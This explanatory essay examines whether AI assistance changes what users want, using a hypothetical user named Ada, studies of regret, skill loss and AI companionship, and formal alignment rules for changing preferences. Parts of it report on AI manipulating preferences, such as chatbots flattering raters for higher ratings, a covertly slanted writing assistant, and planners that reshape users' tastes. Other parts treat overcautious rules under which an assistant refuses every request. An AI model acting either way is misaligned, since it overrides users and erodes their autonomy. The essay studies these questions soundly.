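Roughly 270 of the 1.5 million conversations were of this kind. The true number is probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the AI. We also don't know how many people sent such a message and were pleased with it, so we can't work out how likely Ada is to regret hers.

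### What a thumbs-up can show

Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and this held for all three kinds of disempowerment. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted somebody else's, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

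People generally didn't dislike these conversations when they rated them. But the ratings don't show whether they would have preferred a different reply, because they didn't see one. People also choose which conversations to rate, and someone asking about a break-up may be more likely to leave a rating than someone asking about a spreadsheet.

A rating is even weaker evidence of later endorsement, since Ada can rate the conversation before her sister has read the letter. The low ratings among people who had acted don't establish that anyone changed their mind, because the researchers didn't follow the same people from approval to regret. They also identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, and people who say they regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly.

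Even a later verdict needs some interpretation, because it may reflect how things turned out. If Ada's sister writes back furiously, Ada may regret the apology just as she would have regretted one she wrote herself. If her sister forgives her, Ada may be delighted with a letter that sounded nothing like her. "It wasn't me" is therefore better evidence than "I regretted it instantly", because it concerns whose letter it was. Approval can also mislead, since a man whom an AI has convinced that his colleagues are spying on him will probably still think the conversation was excellent.

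Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings, usually through a "preference model" that predicts which replies people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies. Although users seem to like such replies, picking the replies the model scored highest didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common.

### Working alone after the AI has gone

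Ada can regret losing an ability only if she notices the loss, and abilities can fade unnoticed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) looked for such losses in three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some, chosen at random, had a sidebar AI assistant preloaded with the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to do alone. Participants could skip problems, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

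| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, better design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment avoided this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

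How people used the assistant also seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the people who had the assistant said they mainly asked it for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who mainly asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who had never had the assistant. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about learning fractions.

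Lost practice is enough to explain the lower solving rates, just as it could explain why nursing-home residents did worse at a puzzle after staff had helped them with it. Skipping a problem is closer to a preference, because the person has decided not to try. But she may also skip it because she expects to fail or is annoyed at losing access to the assistant. Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest two explanations. Fast answers may change how long people expect a task to take, so that working alone feels harder than it used to, which would mean their taste for effort has changed. People who never struggle with a problem may also not find out what they can do, in which case they have only lost confidence. The experiments can't separate these explanations, and because the test came straight after 10 to 15 minutes of work, we don't know whether either effect would last until the next day.

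### AI tutors

Students who take a course presumably want to learn from it, so a tutor that lowers their grades works against that goal. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, ran a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American university. When they compared sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses the drop was 0.29, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Activity in the university's online learning system fell by 0.90 standard deviations, so students may have been using the tutor in place of the course's own exercises.

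Other randomized trials found gains. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports an improvement of 0.32 standard deviations, measured mostly in supervised pen-and-paper exams. In 18 Tennessee middle schools, *One Click Away* found gains of only 0.06 to 0.08 over a school year from practice software with an AI tutor that coached students without giving them answers. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that students preparing for an exam learned more with an AI tutor and didn't read any less.

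Correlations are much less informative. Zhang (2026), in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*, reports on a study of 26,000 Chinese students in which those who used AI for homework scored about 20% lower in exams. But students who were already struggling may be more likely to use AI.

So AI help doesn't always make people less able. The gain of 0.32 came from help that instructors had designed, though the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure that this was the reason. Ada has no teacher, and nobody has designed her assistant's help around what she wants to be able to do. In that respect she is more like the people who had answers in the sidebar.

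Test scores also measure what students can do, not what they want. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* describes a semester-long experiment in which an instructor asked students in his own classroom about their intentions. Students with access to AI had stronger intentions to keep using it. But they also reported saving time and understanding more, so they may just have found it useful. They also became more likely to prefer their own answers to the AI's, which would be surprising if help always created a wish for more help.

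### Choosing help against a longer-run interest

Someone can also accept help that leaves her worse off even though what she wants hasn't changed. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) use a mathematical model of a junior researcher to show how this could happen. In each period she chooses between a short project, which yields a payoff of 1 immediately if it succeeds, and a long project, which yields a larger payoff but only in the next period. She starts with low skill and can become highly skilled by the next period if she does the work herself, but she learns nothing if an AI does it.

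The long project brings her no reward today, so to choose it she has to resist the rewards she could have today. In the model, resisting makes her worse off by the square of the best immediate reward she gives up, multiplied by a number for how difficult she finds self-control.

Suppose she succeeds 40% of the time when she works alone with low skill, the AI succeeds 80% of the time, and she always succeeds once she is skilled. A successful long project is worth 2 to her, after allowing for the wait, and her self-control number is 0.5. These figures are invented, but the formulas are Fudenberg and Levine's. For the long project they give:

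| Situation | Expected payoff | Cost of self-control | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low skill, no AI available | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Low skill, AI available, she works alone | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Low skill, the AI does the work | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 | 1.28 |
| High skill, she works alone | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.5 × 1² = 0.5 | 1.5 |

When the AI becomes available, self-control becomes four times as hard for her, even if she never uses the AI. She could now have it do a short project and expect 0.8 today, up from 0.4 before. Self-control is hardest for the skilled researcher, because she is giving up a certain 1, so the difficulty does not come from low skill.

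Suppose she gives the present period a quarter of the weight and all later periods together three quarters. Working alone is worth ¼ × 0.48 + ¾ × 1.5 = 1.245. Leaving the work to the AI is worth 1.28 in every period, so she willingly uses the AI and stays unskilled. If the AI had never existed, she would have worked alone and got ¼ × 0.72 + ¾ × 1.5 = 1.305, which is slightly better. If self-control took no effort, working alone would be worth 1.7 against 1.6 for using the AI, and she would choose to learn.

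An AI can change her behaviour even if she doesn't use it. Suppose her self-control number is 1. Before the AI arrives, doing the long project herself is worth 0.64 to her, and doing the short one herself is worth 0.4. Once the AI is available, those values fall to 0.16 and 0.24. If she cares enough about the future, she will still work alone to learn, but she will switch to the short project. But when long projects are valuable enough, the AI can instead make staying unskilled so unpleasant that she learns a skill she would otherwise have done without.

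The model shows that such a trap is possible, but it doesn't show that many people are in one. The trap also depends on a skilled person doing better than the AI. If the AI succeeded every time, leaving the work to it would be worth 1.5 in every period, the same as being skilled, so there would be nothing to gain by learning. The assistant probably already writes Ada's official letters as well as she could if she learned. It probably can't replace her own skill at getting on with her sister, because it can write to her sister but can't be close to her on Ada's behalf.

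The researcher's tastes never change, so she has no adaptive preference for anyone to correct. A way to keep the offer out of sight would help her. Ada's idea of requiring two days' notice before the assistant may write to her sister would do roughly that, and it would rest on her own judgement rather than the assistant's.

### When people want more of what they like less

The best evidence that using AI changes what people want is about companionship rather than help with chores. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager to form a relationship, and randomly assigned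 each person to one.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, people who had talked to the warm versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100 after allowing for what they had said at the start. In a separate trial where people talked to the AI only once, there was no clear difference a month later. The warm versions brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health, and people didn't find them any more helpful.

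People wanted more of something they enjoyed less over time, which fits the argument of Ada's critics very well. But the comparison is between warm and cold versions, so part of the difference may come from the cold versions putting people off. People also still found the warm versions a little more engaging at the end, and some may just have learned that they like talking to a friendly AI. Similarly, if someone tries olives for the first time and buys a jar the next day, we wouldn't say that the olives distorted her preferences, because she has learned that she likes them.

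Kirk and colleagues also classed 23% of individual participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They measured "wanting" here by how sad people felt when conversations ended, but someone can be sad that a conversation is over without wanting another. Even so, this trial comes closer than the others to showing a changed preference, because the researchers assigned the exposure at random and asked about future wishes both before and after it.

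### Values that change in one part of life

Help may also change what a person cares about, even if she doesn't want any more help than before. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez argue in *Autonomy by Design* (2025) that AI decision-support systems can do this in one area of life without affecting others. A doctor might gradually adopt an AI's bias about diagnosis while her politics remain her own. They distinguish this from losing skills. People can often regain a skill by working without the AI for a while, but a changed value is harder to notice and undo because the person may now be using it to judge.

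Buijsman and colleagues argue that a shift in a person's values is authentic only if she can become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether the new values fit who she is. They cite evidence that people pick up an AI's leanings without noticing, and infer that small shifts of this kind could add up over years of use.

One of the experiments they cite, by Jakesch and colleagues, asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, with help from a writing assistant that secretly favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched their own view, and 30% when it didn't. In another, by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with help from a biased AI kept making the AI's mistakes when they later worked without it.

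This supports the argument only in part. Misreading an image is an error, not a new value. Both experiments tested people soon after they had used the AI, so the build-up over years is still a prediction. People who didn't notice a slant might well have been able to see it if somebody had pointed it out. The effect also depends on which way the AI leans, not on how much it helps, and Ada could also pick up a slant from a newspaper she reads every morning.

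The risk for Ada comes from the drafts of her letters to her sister. If Ada gives way slightly more in each draft than she would have on her own, she may come to believe that giving way is something sisters owe each other, while her views on music and money stay the same. She could check this by rereading a letter she wrote two years ago. If she finds that she has changed, she can decide whether she approves.

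### Lost practice, changed wants and regret

The lower grades and the unsolved fractions are signs of lost practice. They give Ada a reason to keep writing some letters herself if she wants to stay good at it, but they don't show that her wish for help is distorted. The skipped problems could reflect less confidence or less liking for effort. Only the companionship trial gives fairly direct evidence of a change in what people wanted, and that change was small.

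People who regretted sending messages Claude wrote could say "it wasn't me" because they still had their original values. So people do sometimes ask AI for help they wouldn't endorse, but the clearest examples are people whose values had not adapted to the help. Someone whose values had adapted would probably be content and would sincerely give the conversation a thumbs-up, so she would be much harder to find by looking for regret.

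A better test would be to randomly give people different amounts of help for several months, then ask whether they wish they had been given less. Researchers could also ask them at the start how much help they would later be glad to have had. If someone's two answers differed, researchers would still have to find out whether she had learned something about the help or only got used to it.

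## How an AI system could be told to weigh such requests

Nobody has run that experiment, but Ada's assistant still has to answer her tonight. If it is an AI system, its developers must give it some rule for requests that its own earlier help may have shaped. A good rule would let it give such a request less weight only when there is reason to.

### What people choose, and what else an AI could follow

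The system could infer what people prefer from what they do. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives three reasons against this: people sometimes want things that harm them, they sometimes want to control how others live, and their preferences are adaptive, a point for which he cites Sen. An AI that learned from Jayamma's behaviour would conclude that low pay suited her.

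Gabriel discusses people who have come to want less. An AI that learned from Ada's behaviour would have a further problem, because it may have caused some of that behaviour. If each letter it writes makes her a little more likely to ask for another, it will still count her next request as fresh evidence that she wants letters written.

The system could instead follow the preferences a person would have if she were rational and well informed. It would give less weight to Ada's request if she made it only because she wrongly believed her own letters were clumsy. But as Gabriel notes, Hume thought a rational and fully informed person could want anything at all, so Ada might still ask for the letter even if she were both.

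Or the system could serve her interests, such as health, close relationships and autonomy, regardless of what she wants. It could then decide that her bond with her sister matters more than her free evening, and refuse to write. It could find a similar reason to refuse almost any other request. Counting autonomy among her interests would limit this a little, but the system would still decide how much autonomy counts.

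Gabriel prefers moral principles, which can combine a person's own directions with fixed limits. One of his examples is Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to do as they wish unless they would harm someone else. An assistant that followed it would write Ada's apology but might refuse to write a cruel letter to her sister. Gabriel thinks developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to settle which moral theory is true. That would protect Ada from an assistant with strong views about how she should live. But the harm principle gives the assistant no reason to discount a request that affects only her.

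### When help changes the preferences

Developers often train AI systems to maximise a reward, a number that represents how well the system serves its users. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that this usually assumes people's preferences stay the same. In their model, a person's state of mind includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and it determines how she scores the AI's actions. Those actions can change her state of mind as well as the world, so she may score an action badly today and well tomorrow because the action itself changed how she scores it.

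If one plan scores best by every state of mind the person could reach, the AI can simply follow it. Otherwise somebody has to decide whose scores count. Ada's letters show how much depends on that decision. Suppose the assistant can write none, some or all of her personal letters in each of two months. At the start she would like it to write some of them. A month of any help gives her new tastes, by which she would rather it wrote them all, and a month without help brings her old tastes back. These imaginary scores show how much she likes each arrangement for a month:

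| Ada's tastes | It writes none | It writes some | It writes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| New | 1 | 5 | 8 |

There are nine possible plans for the two months. The next table shows the total scores for four of them, and none of the other five has the highest total in any column.

| Plan | By her tastes at the start | By her tastes in each month | By her tastes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
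| None, then none | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Some, then some | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Some, then all | 6 + 1 = 7 | 6 + 8 = 14 | 5 + 8 = 13 |
| All, then all | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

If the assistant goes by her tastes at the start, it should write some of the letters in both months, even though she asks for more in the second. If it goes by her tastes in each month, it should write some in the first month and all in the second, which is also what she would ask for. If it goes by her tastes at the end, it should write all of them from the beginning, even though she would hate that at first.

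Only the rule that uses her initial tastes discounts her second request, but it would also discount any other change of mind. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a man wants while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. Under this rule, the chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns after he had begun to question them. The rule can also make people miserable. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original ambition would keep him writing poems anyway.

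The rule that uses Ada's tastes at the end has the opposite fault. It never discounts a request that she is happy with afterwards, and it lets the assistant ignore her at the start if it can later change her tastes so that she approves. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this rule, because people compare replies after reading them. A chatbot can then get higher ratings by flattering the rater.

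An assistant that uses Ada's tastes in each month may still ignore her first request if it plans ahead for the highest total. The method looks safest because Ada got what she asked for in the example. But she would not in a version where only a month of having all her letters written changes her tastes, and the change is permanent. If the assistant does as she asks, it writes some letters each month and scores 6 each time, for a total of 24 over four months. If it writes them all from the start, it scores 1 in the first month and 8 in each of the next three, for a total of 25. Over three months, doing as she asks would score higher, with 18 against 17.

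Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. They assume that there are only two possible sets of tastes and that the AI can cause an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's average long-run score can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Making the AI plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem. A recommender system that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait because it doesn't account for the later loss of trust.

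### Rules meant to prevent unwanted influence

Carroll and colleagues compare five more rules. Applied to the original two-month example, they give these plans:

| Rule | Plan for Ada's letters | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tastes she would have had without the assistant | Some, then some | It can't help her improve on those tastes |
| Use her tastes in each month, but don't alter how they develop | None, then some | The assistant may be able to do very little |
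| Use her present tastes and ignore the future | Some, then all | It misses harm that appears later |
| Use one set of tastes chosen in advance | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| Choose a plan that every set of tastes accepts | Some, then some | Often only doing nothing passes |

The rule against altering her tastes allows help in the second month only because the example ends before her new tastes could affect anything.

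The last rule in the table comes closest to giving a good reason to discount Ada's second request. Under this rule, a plan passes if it scores at least as high as doing nothing by both her old tastes and her new ones. Writing some letters in both months scores 12 by her old tastes and 10 by her new ones, compared with 8 and 2 for doing nothing. Writing some letters in the first month and all of them in the second scores only 7 by her old tastes, so it fails. Of the fixed plans that pass, writing some letters in both months scores highest by both sets of tastes. The assistant therefore declines the request for extra help after taking both her earlier and later tastes into account.

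But the result is fragile. If her old score for writing every letter herself were 7 instead of 4, doing nothing would be the only plan to pass, and the assistant would write no letters, however often she asked. Doing nothing may be a cautious choice for a system that recommends videos, but an assistant that does nothing refuses every request, so the rule ends up overriding her.

Carroll and colleagues also show that the same numbers can apply to influence that most people would welcome. If the letters were instead invitations that a shy person accepts, a plan that gives him a taste for company might seem kind. A developer therefore can't pick the right rule from the scores alone, because someone has to judge what sort of change the plan causes.

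### What Ada would want if she knew more

Another approach is to treat a wiser Ada's tastes as the correct ones. Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition in this category. Under this 2004 proposal by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a very powerful AI would do what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree. He meant it for humanity as a whole, but a developer could give Ada's assistant a similar rule. The assistant would predict what she would want if she remembered what writing to her sister was like and knew how each letter would turn out. If that Ada would rather write the apology herself, her present request would count for less.

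This rule may not be enough, though it sounds well suited to the problem because knowledge might separate what Ada has learned from what she has only got used to. In the two-month example, Ada could know every relevant fact throughout and still score having all her letters written for her at 1 before her tastes changed and 8 afterwards. The assistant would then have to decide whether to base its picture of her wiser self on Ada before the change or after it.

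No one can check the prediction by asking the wiser Ada, either. The assistant could dismiss any objection from the present Ada, a danger Berlin saw in appeals to a person's "real" self, so the rule would let it discount every request she makes.

The prediction can still be useful if the assistant treats it as a reason to tell her what she doesn't know. Suppose it predicts that she wouldn't want the letter if she knew that her sister had already forgiven her. It can tell her that her sister has forgiven her, and she can decide whether she still wants the letter.

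### When an assistant may overrule someone

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, make the chance to tell someone a fact part of their test for justified paternalism. They describe two friends talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he boards a downtown train, and the other pulls him off. London and Heidari think she is justified in doing so if four conditions hold:

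1. She knows what he would choose if he were well informed and had thought it over.
2. He doesn't know some fact that would change his mind.
3. She has no way to tell him in time.
4. Pulling him off the train does not burden him more than the risk of a wrong journey warrants.

Ada's request for an apology almost certainly fails this test. She knows she is asking for a letter to her sister, and the assistant can tell her about anything she has missed before it writes. The same is true of nearly everything people ask for in a conversation. An assistant that followed London and Heidari could treat her request as weak evidence of what is good for her, but it could almost never refuse her for her own good.

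They allow more interference when people arrange it themselves. Their example is someone who, while sober, installs software that stops him from sending messages while drunk. Ada's two days' notice for letters to her sister would work similarly.

London and Heidari also set two conditions on any interaction with an AI system, using ideas from Sen and Nussbaum. After the interaction, the person must still have at least one way of living that is above the threshold for every basic capability. For each of the best lives that were open to her before, judged by her own considered values, she must also still have one that is at least as good. Losing the ability to write official letters would probably break neither condition, but losing the ability to be close to her sister might break the second if that closeness were part of every life she thought best. Extra free evenings wouldn't automatically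 make up for that loss, because the model scores different values separately and does not add them together.

So an assistant could have a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on how Ada's request arose. But the model describes her options at the time of the interaction and treats her abilities and considered values as fixed. If each letter slightly weakens her ability to deal with her sister, every letter may still be acceptable when judged alone. And if the letters gradually change what she values, the model doesn't specify which values to judge them by. London and Heidari do note that an AI's faults do more damage when someone relies on it for something important.

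### Limiting how much an assistant may change someone

Gradual change is the main concern of Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*. They build on the model of Carroll and colleagues, but think the rule that every set of tastes must accept would too often recommend doing nothing. They believe that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so developers should govern that influence. The system would pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being within five limits:

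- It should not cause lasting conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper commitments.
- She should approve of what happened, judging by her preferences at the end.
- It should not change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Requiring Ada's approval at the end does little to restrain her assistant. If it writes all her letters for two months, she scores the plan at 16 and would change nothing. If it writes only some of them, she scores that plan at 10 and wishes the assistant had done more. By this standard, the assistant does better by changing her tastes completely than by holding back.

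The limit on changing her preferences therefore has to be the main restraint on the assistant. Kanwal and Tran compare how a person's preferences develop with the system and under some baseline, and add up the differences over time. Suppose we could measure Ada's wish for help from 0 to 100, and it would stay at 20 without the assistant. With the assistant, it rises to 24, 28, 32 and 36 in successive months. The differences are 4, 8, 12 and 16, totalling 24 after three months and 40 after four. If the limit were 30, the assistant would have to plan for a smaller change, perhaps by writing fewer letters or by teaching her as it went.

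An assistant with this limit could give Ada less help than she asks for without claiming that she is confused. It couldn't use the limit against every request. If she broke her wrist, she would want more help with or without the assistant, so the baseline would rise too and the difference might not grow.

But the limit depends on choices that Kanwal and Tran leave open, including how to measure preferences, how much change to allow and what to use as the baseline. They suggest that for an educational system the baseline might be a human tutor. If the baseline for Ada is a human secretary who would have written all her letters, the assistant may have changed her no more than the secretary would, and the limit would then allow all of its help. Welcome changes also count toward the limit, such as a new love of the cello that Ada develops because the assistant encouraged her.

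### Giving the assistant a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards of that job, while a general-purpose system would follow the ideal of a good assistant. One of the paper's reasons is that it is unclear what aligning a system with someone's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict.

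On this view, the same request can deserve different weight from different helpers. If Ada hires a writing tutor and then asks it to write the whole letter, the tutor has a good reason to refuse that a secretary would not have, because she hired it to teach her. Neither helper needs a theory about how her wish arose. Ada can also dismiss the tutor and hire the secretary, and this freedom to choose the helper's role is a strong protection against a helper that discounts all her requests.

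It is harder to say what the ideal of a good assistant requires. Martin thinks a good assistant would make Ada write to her sister herself, while Ada thinks it would write the letter for her. Negotiation might settle the matter, but if everyone involved has had an assistant for years, their shared standard may have formed the same way Ada's request did. The negotiators would ideally include people who have lived without an assistant and people who can't live without one.

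Developers already publish rules of this kind. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's formal framework for how its models should behave, including a chain of command that determines whose instructions take priority. A company that builds a tutoring app could therefore tell the model to give hints instead of answers, much as Ada's tutor would.

OpenAI also wants responses to benefit the user, not to aim at revenue or at time on the site that does the user no good. That would rule out flattering Ada into asking for more letters. It limits how far the assistant can serve the company's interest in her dependence, and that interest deserves more suspicion than her contentment. But if she asks sincerely and the letter seems useful to her, this principle alone gives the assistant little reason to discount the request.

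According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This could matter if Ada wrongly says she has always written badly, because the assistant could correct her and still write the letter.

### What a benchmark can test

A published rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, so researchers also test how models behave. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 AI models supported human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to shape her own future. For each of six kinds of behaviour, an AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another model marked the 20 models' replies out of ten, taking off points for listed faults. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

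| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 12.8% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an unusual value ahead of an ordinary benefit such as money | 41.6% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false claim in a detailed message | 30.7% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision for him | 38.7% |
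| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 30.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 37.2% |

Anthropic's models had the best results overall but the lowest average for avoiding value manipulation, at 23.3%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how today's assistants behave.

The learning tests are the most revealing for Ada's case. The user asked the model not to give the answer, but the typical reply explained the method and then gave the answer. The models were helping more than the person wanted, like the care-home staff who took over tasks that residents could do themselves. An assistant could avoid this mistake by doing what the person asked, without discounting any request.

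The tests on important decisions reward the opposite behaviour. The user begs the model to decide, often because he is under stress, and the model loses points if it does. Sturgeon and colleagues justify this partly by how little one message reveals about someone. That is a good reason for caution with a stranger who asks whether to quit his job, but a weaker reason for Ada's assistant, which has months of information about her, to refuse to decide what she should concede to her sister.

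A high score therefore requires a model to go along with some requests and resist others, and people can reasonably disagree about which. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users might prefer a model with a lower score. They had 468 people mark a sample of the replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the AI marker's agreement with people's average marks was 0.58. Individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The AI marker and the people agreed least about what encourages learning.

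Each test is also a single message, so the benchmark can't show whether a model treats someone's fiftieth request for a letter differently from her first. Researchers could test this by giving an assistant the same request from Ada with three histories. In one, she has tried to write to her sister and found she no longer can. In another, she has been happy with the assistant's letters. In the third, she has broken her wrist. Under the limits on discounting proposed earlier, the assistant should raise a concern only in the first case, and should write the letter in all three if she still wants it. If it questioned her in all three, it would be treating any use of help as a warning sign.
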